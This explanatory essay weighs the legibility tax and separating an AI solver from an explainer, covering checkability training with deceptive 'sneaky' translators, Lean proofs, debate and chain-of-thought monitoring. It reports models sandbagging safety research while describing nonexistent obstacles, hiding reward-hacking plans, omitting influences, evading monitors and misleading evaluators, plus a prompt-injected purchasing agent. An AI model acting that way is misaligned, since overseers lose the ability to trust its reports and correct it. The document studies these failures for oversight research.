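This arrangement needs the weaker definition of completeness, which doesn't require a right answer to every problem. Suppose the solver concludes that each flatmate owes $100 for paint, when the right answer is $75. A faithful translator has to argue for $100, so training can't make it complete in the original sense. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject that argument.

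Even with an ideal verifier, the system would be no more accurate than the solver, but users would know which answers to rely on. The explanations would have to make the solver's mistakes detectable, even though the faithful translator's task is to argue for the solver's answers, including the wrong ones.

### The theorem and its limit

Kim and Lee adapt the theorem by Kirchner and colleagues, in which the verifier moves first, to let the solver make mistakes. They prove that the outcome is an equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful to the solver's answers and the translator and verifier are complete and sound.

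The proof assumes that the verifier does best when it scores every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. It also assumes that a translation that fits its role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and that among translations that fit, a more convincing one gets a higher reward.

One direction of the proof is short. If the translator is faithful and the pair is complete and sound, the verifier makes no errors, so it can't improve. The faithful translator earns the most it can, since the verifier accepts its translation when the solver is right and would reject any defence of the answer when the solver is wrong. The sneaky translator can't do better because the verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0.

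The other direction starts from an equilibrium and rules out each possible failure:

1. A perfect classifier, meaning a verifier that always scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, would make no errors whatever the translator did. The verifier moves first and could choose to be one, so at equilibrium it must do equally well on the translations it receives.
2. Completeness follows, because a score below 1 for a correct faithful translation would be an error.
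3. If some wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky translator would earn more by switching to it. At equilibrium it has no better option, so no such solution exists and the verifier is sound.
4. If the faithful translator had changed the solver's answer, it would earn more by restoring it. At equilibrium it must therefore be faithful.

The first step is weak because a solution counts as correct whenever its final answer is correct. A perfect classifier could therefore solve each problem itself and compare its result with the last line of the translation, ignoring the rest. With this verifier, a translator could write gibberish followed by the solver's answer and still meet all three conditions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the explanations are readable, or even that their steps are valid.

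Legibility matters when the verifier is too weak to solve the problems alone, but such a verifier may be unable to classify perfectly. In that case, the proof does not show that an equilibrium ensures completeness and soundness. Kirchner and colleagues' proof has the same gap.

### How the reward treats the solver's mistakes

The reward in the experiment differs from the one in the theorem. The translator writes four solutions for the same problem and role. Kim and Lee convert each verifier probability *v* into a logit, ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)), which is positive when *v* is above 50% and negative when it is below. They subtract the average of the four logits and divide by their standard deviation to get a normalised score. In the faithful role, the reward is then:

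- −2 if the translation changes the solver's answer
- −2 if it keeps the answer but its normalised score is zero or below
- the normalised score if it keeps the answer, scores above zero and the solver was right
- minus the normalised score if it keeps the answer, scores above zero and the solver was wrong.

The sneaky role works in a similar way. A wrong answer with a positive normalised score earns that score, and anything else earns −2.

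Kim and Lee give no worked example, so the scores in this table are invented to show what the formula does. All four translations keep the solver's answer, and the verifier's logits for them are 3, 1, −1 and −3.

| Verifier's probability | Logit | Normalised score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
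| 27% | −1 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| 5% | −3 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is right, the most convincing translation gets the highest reward, as intended. When the solver is wrong, the change of sign penalises the most convincing translation more than the second most convincing. But the translations that the verifier rated least likely to be right, which may be the ones where the mistake is easiest to see, are penalised most, and the highest reward still goes to a translation that is more convincing than average.

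This holds for any four scores. Their normalised values can't exceed 1.73, so a faithful translation with an above-average score always loses less than the fixed penalty of 2.

The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three. For the wrong answer in the example, this gives adjustments of about +0.14, +1.33, −0.74 and −0.74. Training would therefore make the most convincing translation of the wrong answer slightly more likely. The effect is weaker than for a right answer, where the most convincing translation gets about +2.53. The next verifier also trains on the wrong answer's translations, labelled as wrong, and may learn to reject them, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so quickly enough.

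A developer could remove the −2 penalty for unconvincing translations when the solver is wrong. An explanation with a visible mistake would then receive a higher reward than one with a hidden mistake. Kim and Lee suggest other reward formulas for future work but do not report results for this one.

The reward also prevents the translator from repairing the solver's work. If the translator finds that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 2.875 and changes a wrong answer of $100 to $75, it earns −2. Keeping the roles apart makes the system's accuracy easy to predict, but the translator can't correct the errors it finds.

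### Eight rounds of training

Kim and Lee used the same models and problems as in their single-model run, but Llama-2-7b-chat now served as both solver and translator. They collected 16 solutions per problem from the trained solver, which gave them 128,000 problem-solution pairs for training the translator and the verifier.

The solver had already trained for eight passes on the translator's half of the problems, so it was probably more accurate on them than on new problems. If so, the translator's training data contained fewer of the solver's mistakes than its inputs would in use. The verifier's half was new to the solver, so the verifier was trained on a more realistic sample of those mistakes.

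Each new verifier learned from the translations of all rounds so far, with twice as much weight on each round as on the one before. After round 3, the weights were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8, so just over half of the verifier's examples came from the latest translator. Kirchner and colleagues had given earlier rounds equal shares. Weighting recent rounds more heavily focuses training on the newest deceptions, though it might also make the verifier more likely to lose its ability to catch old ones.

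The translator's part of each round ended after eight passes through the data, or earlier if sneaky translations scored higher on average than faithful translations of correct solutions. Kim and Lee completed eight rounds. The sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1 to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. In the faithful role, the share of translations that kept the solver's answer rose towards 100%.

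### What the accuracy figures show

After translation, 56.9% of the answers to the 1,024 test problems were right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for the single model trained in the older game. Answer faithfulness, the share of translations that ended in the solver's answer, was 99.8%.

With 1,024 problems, these percentages mean that the solver got 584 right, 583 were still right after translation, and translation changed two answers. The legibility tax, measured against the solver, is therefore one problem in 1,024, a difference small enough that it could easily change if the answers were sampled again.

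The near-100% answer faithfulness and the small accuracy gap between solver and translator are almost the same finding. Translation can change accuracy only by changing answers, so the gap can't be larger than the share of answers that changed, which is about 0.2% here.

High answer faithfulness is also easy to achieve. The faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it, so the translator only has to copy one number. A program that deleted the solver's working and printed only the last line would be 100% faithful and 57.0% accurate. The experiment does show that checkability training can run for eight rounds without making the answers less accurate, because the training to convince a verifier never updates the solver's weights. That result doesn't show whether the explanations became easier to check.

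The separated system also generates more text. The solver and the translator can each use up to 2,048 tokens on a problem, and the translator has to process the solver's text before it starts. The smaller loss in accuracy therefore comes with more computation.

### Reasoning summaries

Developers of leading proprietary models already separate the reasoning a model uses to reach an answer from the text that users see. They show users a final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning, which is why Roytburg and colleagues left these models out of their study. The same model may write both texts, so the solver and the explainer can be two stages of one model's work rather than separate models.

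A final answer that includes its supporting steps can serve as a translation, since a reader can check it without the hidden reasoning. A summary of the reasoning instead describes how the model reached its answer, and may leave out what a reader needs to check. For the paint problem, a summary might read, "I added the areas, worked out the number of gallons and split the cost." This is clear, but it describes the correct solution, which ends at $75, and the wrong one, which ends at $100, equally accurately, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart.

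In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, found by an internal version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the three accounts released for each result: a manuscript for mathematicians, a proof that a computer can check, and a model's "narration of its thinking process".

OpenAI followed in October with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It provided abridged reasoning summaries for only ten of these families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The lack of summaries need not prevent readers from checking the finished arguments in the other families, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found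 it.

### Translating proofs for a computer

Research-level proofs are hard to check even for mathematicians. OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof and noted that it was difficult to establish without expert review whether the model's proofs were correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). One solution is to translate the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean then takes the place of the verifier, and whoever writes the Lean version is the explainer.

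In the August release, the model found the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, excluding the later writing. The manuscript ran to 249 pages. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files did not contain "sorry", the command that lets an author leave a step unproved.

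Translating a solution into Lean takes extra time. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The second stage added about a fifth to the time, but the search did not have to produce text that Lean could read.

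#### Soundness without a learned verifier

A trained verifier estimates whether a solution is right, and a persuasive wrong one can mislead it. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules, so fluent writing doesn't help a wrong proof pass, and nobody has to train a sneaky translator to make Lean more robust. The difficulty is completeness, because Lean can accept a correct argument only after someone has translated all of it into Lean.

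About 42% of the main results in the October release had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The lack of a Lean version doesn't count against a result, but it means readers have to rely on the manuscript.

On October 7, a day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Mint, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean would not have accepted a step that depended on the wrong sign, so translating the whole argument into Lean would have exposed the error or required a repair. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable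 but worries about the proofs without a Lean check, which make up more than half of the total.

#### Correct proofs that people can't follow

A Lean proof lets people confirm a result without understanding it. To understand it, they still need a manuscript, and OpenAI's manuscripts varied in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Infobae also cites Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, who wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI had people edit the text for at least one result, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable.

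A mathematical result may need two explainers, one that writes for a computer and another that writes for people. A system that writes good Lean proofs could still write poor manuscripts, and the Lean check would not reveal this. The check also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out.

#### Matching the Lean proof to the paper

After a proof passes Lean's check, people still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one the paper claims, because a small change in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. If they want the check to cover the paper's argument, they also have to confirm that the Lean proof follows the same steps.

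The Navier–Stokes proof failed this second comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean version did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Both texts reach the same conclusion, much as a faithful translation keeps the solver's answer. But the computer has checked only the steps in the code, so mathematicians who want to rely on the paper's argument still have to check it themselves.

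## Checking whether separation removes the cost

Kim and Lee's separated system gets almost as many answers right as its solver does alone, but it would do so even if the translator's explanations were nonsense. Showing that separation removes the tax therefore also requires testing the explanations, including those for the solver's mistakes, and considering what readers lose when they no longer see the solver's own text.

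### Whether the explanation supports the answer

An explanation can end in the right answer without justifying it. This fault appears in the full set of outputs that Kim and Lee print for one problem. The task is to find the total number of books borrowed from a library over two days, given that people borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the solver multiplied 42 by 3 and stopped at 126. After training for correctness, it also added the original 42 and reached the right answer, 168.

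The untrained translator turned this into five wordy steps. The first three only restated the problem, but the last carried out the addition. By round 8, the translator had cut the text to two steps and left out the addition. Kim and Lee describe the result as a much shorter proof that gets straight to the point. The table compares it with the sneaky translator's text from the same round.

| Step | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
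|---|---|---|
| Books borrowed yesterday | 42 | 42 |
| Books borrowed today | 3 × 42 = 126 | 3 × 42 = 126 |
| Addition of the two days | missing | missing |
| Stated answer | 168 | 126 |

Both translators left out the addition, though Kim and Lee say that leaving it out is how the sneaky one became sneakier. The two texts contain the same calculations and differ only in their stated answers. To accept one and reject the other, a verifier would have to work out the total itself, which Kim and Lee's theorem allows.

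Most readers can add 42 and 126, so the omission does little harm here. In a harder problem, the reader might not be able to supply the missing step. The prompt instructed the translator to explain every step without logical leaps, but the reward depended only on the final answers and the verifier's score. One example can't show how often translations lose a necessary step. Kim and Lee ran no human study, so they claim only that legibility can improve "qualitatively".

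A developer can look for this failure by changing the last line of an explanation and asking readers to judge both versions. If the explanation supports its answer, the new last line will contradict the working, and readers should reject the altered version. In the library example, changing 168 to 126 would make the text look more consistent, because the working stops at 126.

Another useful control is to show some readers the answer with no explanation. If readers judge 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 72% with them, the explanations have added only two percentage points, although 72% might have looked respectable by itself. The readers should be people or models that can't easily solve the problems unaided, and the study should use the same balanced sampling as any other human study of legibility.

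### Whether the explanation follows the solver's reasoning

Even a valid explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee prompted the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but answer faithfulness doesn't measure whether the translator did.

Even when a model explains its own answer, it can leave out what influenced that answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often invented justifications for those answers without mentioning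 the hints.

These percentages depend on what counts as faithful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. A low rate of mentions therefore shows that the text omits something, but not that the rest of the reasoning is false.

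A separate explainer adds a second point where information can be lost. The solver's text may leave out an influence on its answer, and the explainer may then leave out something the solver did write. If a solver mentioned a hint in 25% of the relevant cases and the explainer kept 80% of those mentions, readers would learn of the hint in only 20% of the relevant cases. A perfect explainer could raise this to 25% but no further, because it can only translate what the solver wrote.

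This kind of faithfulness matters little for checking a single answer, but it matters more when people want to know what the solver is trying to do or whether to trust it on the next problem. Suppose a purchasing agent recommends a supplier because a web page contained a hidden instruction to do so. The explainer then writes an accurate comparison showing that this supplier is the cheapest. The recommendation is correct, and the comparison lets the buyer confirm it. But the buyer doesn't learn that outsiders can steer the agent, which may lead it to recommend a more expensive supplier next time.

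A developer could test for this by giving the explainer two solver texts that reach the same answer by different routes. In the flatmates' paint problem, one text might count gallons while the other first works out what a gallon costs each flatmate. If the explainer writes the same explanation for both, it is not reporting the solver's route. This test checks only whether the explanation reflects the solver's text. Researchers need interventions such as Anthropic's hints to check whether that text reflects the solver's actual computation.

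### Whether a checkable explanation exists

People can sometimes know that an argument's conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, while studying debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into a large number of plausible-looking smaller claims. The honest debater may know that at least one of them is false but have no practical way to tell which.

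For example, an explainer might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes of similar size. It divides the possible factors up to the square root into a million ranges and states for each range that it contains no factor. All but one of these statements are true. A standard test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so a critic can be sure that the argument fails. But to point to the false statement, the critic would have to locate the smaller factor, which no publicly known method can do in practice for such a number. A critic who picked 100 ranges at random would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one.

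A judge who rejects every long argument that nobody can check in full would also reject sound ones, including the million-range argument for a number that really is prime. The verifier in a separated system faces the same choice between accepting such arguments, which loses soundness, and rejecting them, which loses completeness. The solver may correctly answer many problems for which no explainer could write an argument that a weaker reader can check.

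One reply is to have Lean check a proof of every small claim. Lean would reject the million-range argument because the false claim has no proof. This works only if somebody can prove the true claims with reasonable effort, and it doesn't extend to arguments whose steps are matters of judgement, such as whether a witness is reliable.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offer another reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They consider questions that a person could settle by following a known procedure if it were not so long. An honest debater can carry out the procedure and find where the opponent's account departs from it. This removes the dishonest side's advantage, but it requires a procedure that people already trust. A solver that recognises the right answer from patterns in its training data may not have such a procedure.

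The same three researchers try to relax this requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second debater no longer has to identify the false claim. In the factoring example, it could give each range the same small chance of containing a factor, and the first debater would have to show which estimate was wrong. Their guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. The million-range argument is not stable, because tiny doubts about each range add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

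The theorems about these protocols concern idealised debaters, so they don't show how often a trained explainer would write stable arguments. Kim and Lee's experiment can't show this either, because a grade-school problem takes only a few steps and a reader can check them all. A better test would use long problems with known answers. The developer would have the explainer defend wrong conclusions, then give experts the right answers and plenty of time to find the first false step. If the experts often failed, the explanations would be obfuscated, even if each sentence was clear.

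### When the solver is wrong

When the solver is wrong, Kim and Lee's faithful and sneaky translators both have the objective of misleading the verifier, as they note in their proof. Safety then depends on soundness, because nothing else in the system would stop a user from accepting the mistake.

These cases were common. The trained solver got 440 of the 1,024 test problems wrong, and the translator had to write arguments for nearly all of those wrong answers. Kim and Lee report average verifier scores during training, but not how many of these translations the verifier would have accepted. The tax can't show this because it doesn't involve the verifier.

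Suppose a solver answers 1,000 problems and gets 570 right, and an explainer keeps every answer. The table shows what would happen with three imaginary verifiers.

| Verifier accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right answers, 10% of wrong ones | 570 | 43 | 7% |
| All right answers, 40% of wrong ones | 570 | 172 | 23% |
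| 80% of right answers, 10% of wrong ones | 456 | 43 | 9% |

The tax as usually calculated is zero with all three verifiers, because translation leaves accuracy at 57%. But a user who relies on the second verifier accepts four times as many wrong answers as one who relies on the first. The third verifier rejects 114 right answers. If users discard whatever it rejects, they get 45.6 right answers per 100 problems instead of 57, a loss of 11.4 points that the usual calculation misses. Researchers who claim "no tax" should therefore report how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, alongside accuracy.

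Such a test should include the solver's own mistakes as well as wrong answers from a sneaky translator. A solver tends to make mistakes on harder problems, where a weak verifier is also likely to struggle. Mixing these cases with easy problems and obvious mistakes would make the verifier look safer than it is.

A developer could also let the explainer reject the solver's answer. If the solver answers that four gallons of paint are needed and the explainer calculates that three are enough, the explainer could report the conflict instead of arguing for four. Users would be better off, but answer faithfulness would fall because some explanations would no longer end in the solver's answer, and Kim and Lee's reward would penalise those explanations.

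### Leaving the solver's text to a monitor

The main safety argument for separation is that a solver has no incentive to conceal its intentions in its chain of thought if the chain of thought earns no reward. OpenAI found that reasoning models often openly state a plan to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that another model can flag it. But when developers apply strong supervision to the chain of thought, models can learn to hide the plan and keep misbehaving.

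Untrained text can also contain things that don't belong in an explanation of the answer. Exame reports that in a November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled user sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Someone who wants to know whether a model behaves differently under test would need to see those remarks, but a tidy solution to the test problem would leave them out.

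OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has sometimes done so by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this affected several OpenAI models, with no clear loss of monitorability. The company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough such pressure would do damage. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The incidents suggest that a limited amount of grading does not necessarily ruin a chain of thought. They are poor evidence about deliberately training a chain of thought to be legible, because that would apply far more pressure.

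#### Monitorability can fall without grading

The text may become less informative even if it is not rewarded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

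OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the direction worried some of the company's staff. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported. In the earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI had treated the models' lack of control as reassuring.

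This may be partly because newer models need to write less. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance also made less of its thinking visible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI had not confirmed that it limited the visible reasoning to gain performance, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting".

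Two months later, OpenAI researchers published a more systematic study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). They measured how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well models can control what they write in one. Performance without a chain of thought improved when the underlying model was better at predicting text, and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

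This weakens the case for separation as a safety measure, though not the case against grading the chain of thought. Even if a developer keeps every grader away from the solver's text, the text may contain less of the solver's reasoning each year. The explainer then has less to translate, and a reader can't tell whether the explanation covers all of the reasoning or only the part the solver wrote down.

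An explainer can't report a decision that the solver never wrote down, and an incident with Astra shows how little the solver's text may reveal. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that the model abandoned working solutions and described nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI presented a coding task as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented a matched task as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the behaviour, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it. One OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse them openly.

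#### Testing whether the solver's text helps

Reading more of the solver's text does not always improve oversight. In a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of the cases that contained a violation when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain the decline. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily allowed it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. Other researchers have found situations where the chain of thought exposed problems that a monitor missed from the actions alone.

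A developer should test the monitor with the solver's actions or answers alone, with the explanation added, and with the solver's text added. The test should count both false alarms and missed violations, and include a monitor from another model family. If the solver's text improves detection, a system that shows people only the explanation needs a monitor that reads the solver's text. If the text makes detection worse, the developer needs to find out why before relying on it.

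The monitor's findings must also stay out of the solver's training. A developer who repeatedly discards solvers that the monitor flags is selecting for clean-looking text, even if no reward depends on how the text looks.

Published results also have to include monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to report it for each model and to weigh it alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For a separated system, that documentation would need separate monitorability scores for the solver's text and the explanation. A high score for the explanation alone could hide a decline in the solver's monitorability,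 and the newest models give reason to expect one. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is in some cases better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

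## Deciding whether a remaining tax is worth paying

A legible system that solves fewer problems can still be the better choice if people catch more of its mistakes. Suppose a checker reads each solution, and users act only on the answers the checker accepts. The choice between an accurate, opaque system and a less accurate, legible one then depends on how many right and wrong answers the checker accepts from each.

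### Counting accepted answers

The table compares four cases, each with 100 problems. The accuracies of 80% and 60% are the round figures from the 2024 experiment. The checker's rates are assumptions.

| System | Accuracy | Checker accepts, of right answers | Checker accepts, of wrong answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
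| Opaque | 80% | 75% | 35% | 60 | 7 | 10.4% |
| Legible | 60% | 85% | 15% | 51 | 6 | 10.5% |
| Opaque, persuasive mistakes | 80% | 75% | 60% | 60 | 12 | 16.7% |
| Separate solver and explainer | 80% | 85% | 15% | 68 | 3 | 4.2% |

In the first two cases, the checker is much better at judging the legible system's solutions but has twice as many wrong ones to catch. Choosing the legible system therefore gives up nine right answers to avoid one accepted error. If a right answer adds 1 point and an accepted error subtracts *r* points, the opaque system scores 60 − 7*r* and the legible one 51 − 6*r*. The legible system scores higher only if *r* is greater than 9, meaning that an accepted error does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

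At that point, however, both systems are worth −3, because their errors lose more than their right answers gain. Using neither is better, so with these rates the legible system is the best choice only for someone who has to use one of the two.

A small change in the assumptions alters this conclusion. If the checker accepted 40% of the opaque system's wrong answers instead of 35%, eight errors would get through and the threshold would fall from 9 to 4.5. The legible system is worth using until an error does 8.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so it would be the best choice when that ratio is between 4.5 and 8.5.

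This decision depends on how often the checker accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues report how often their judges were right on balanced samples, an average that doesn't give the two rates separately. On such samples, the rates assumed here imply that the checker judges 70% of opaque solutions and 85% of legible ones correctly. A checker who accepted 90% of right opaque solutions and 50% of wrong ones would also be right 70% of the time, but the opaque system would then deliver 72 right answers and 10 errors, and the threshold would be 5.25.

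The calculation also assigns each rejected answer a value of zero. If a person has to solve every problem whose answer is rejected, the legible system creates more work, because it has 43 rejections and the opaque system has 33.

### Mistakes that persuade

If the opaque system's mistakes are persuasive and the checker accepts 60% of them, 12 errors get through. Choosing the legible system then means losing nine right answers to avoid six errors, so the threshold falls to 1.5.

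Acceptance rates this high have occurred in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, they had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write tests for it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

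| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, and nobody had told them to deceive. In one programming example, the trained model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's code passed 58.3% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so their carelessness doesn't explain the result.

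The reward seems to have caused much of the persuasion. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Training a baseline only for correctness therefore does little to encourage persuasion, although people may still accept its mistakes because they can't follow the text.

Checkability training rewards convincing text, and it relies on a verifier that has learned from deceptive solutions to catch text that is convincing but wrong. People may be easier to fool than that verifier. If they accepted 35% of the legible system's wrong answers instead of 15%, they would let through 14 errors, twice as many as with the opaque system. The legible system would also deliver fewer right answers than the opaque one.

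Developers can't yet reliably detect this kind of persuasion from a model's internals. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the models in their own study. Developers therefore need to measure how often people accept a system's wrong answers.

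The separated system in the first table gives more right answers and lets through fewer errors than either alternative, so giving up accuracy is not justified, however harmful errors are. But Kim and Lee tested no human readers, so nobody knows whether people can check such a system's explanations as well as the table assumes. The assumption has some room for error, since the checker could accept up to 30% of the separated system's wrong answers before more errors got through than with the legible system.

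### Checking the answer without the solution

Giving up accuracy for legibility makes little sense if a program can check the answer. A program that tests a timetable for clashes can accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. The opaque system would then deliver 80 right answers per 100 and the legible one 60, and the program would reject all the wrong answers from both. A partial check is less safe, as the programming evaluators found when they relied on a few tests of their own.

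Checkability training requires problems with known answers, so it is easiest where users need it least. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that legibility learned on such problems might carry over to problems whose answers nobody knows. Some conclusions are also hard to justify in writing. The paper's example is recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain in words.

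A legibility tax is easier to justify for work such as an engineer's load calculations. A model can be trained on past projects whose answers are known, but the answer for a new building is unknown. A mistake there is expensive, and a reviewer can find it by reading the written working.

### When competition makes a tax too expensive

Even if society would benefit from trading some accuracy for legibility, a company that makes the trade may lose customers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considers several companies with equally capable starting models. Customers who care about a capability will tend to move to the company whose model is best at it, so a company that accepts a performance tax loses business unless its competitors have to accept one too. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers.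 A monopolist would also have an incentive to avoid the tax, though a weaker one, because a less capable model is worth less to its customers.

Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The measures blocked some legitimate uses, and the competitors became more popular. He notes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

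The 10% figure is easier to interpret when the tax is expressed as extra compute. If a model needs four attempts instead of one on a tenth of its tasks to match its competitor, it makes three extra attempts on those tasks and uses 30% more compute overall. (Leike gives 40%, which counts all four attempts.) A company could reduce this by making extra attempts only where errors are most serious. Limiting them to 3% of tasks would bring the tax down to 9%. This works only if the extra attempts restore the lost accuracy.

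Alignment can also make a product more attractive. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to untuned models of similar size. Human evaluators also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to an untuned model with 175 billion. Legible solutions might likewise appeal to customers who have to check the answers, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure.

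#### Automated alignment research

Leike argues that performance taxes matter less when AI systems do alignment research. Such systems don't have to compete for customers, and everyone gains if researchers share the results.

In the first case, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If that work would cost 1% of the new system's development budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax raises the cost to 11%. The cost could still grow too large if the tax compounded from one generation to the next.

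In the second, researchers need to find one solution that works for all later systems. A tax then changes the outcome only if it pushes the cost of finding that solution in time above the amount of money humanity can raise. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the figures. In the first example, a hundredfold cost would make the alignment work as expensive as developing the new system.

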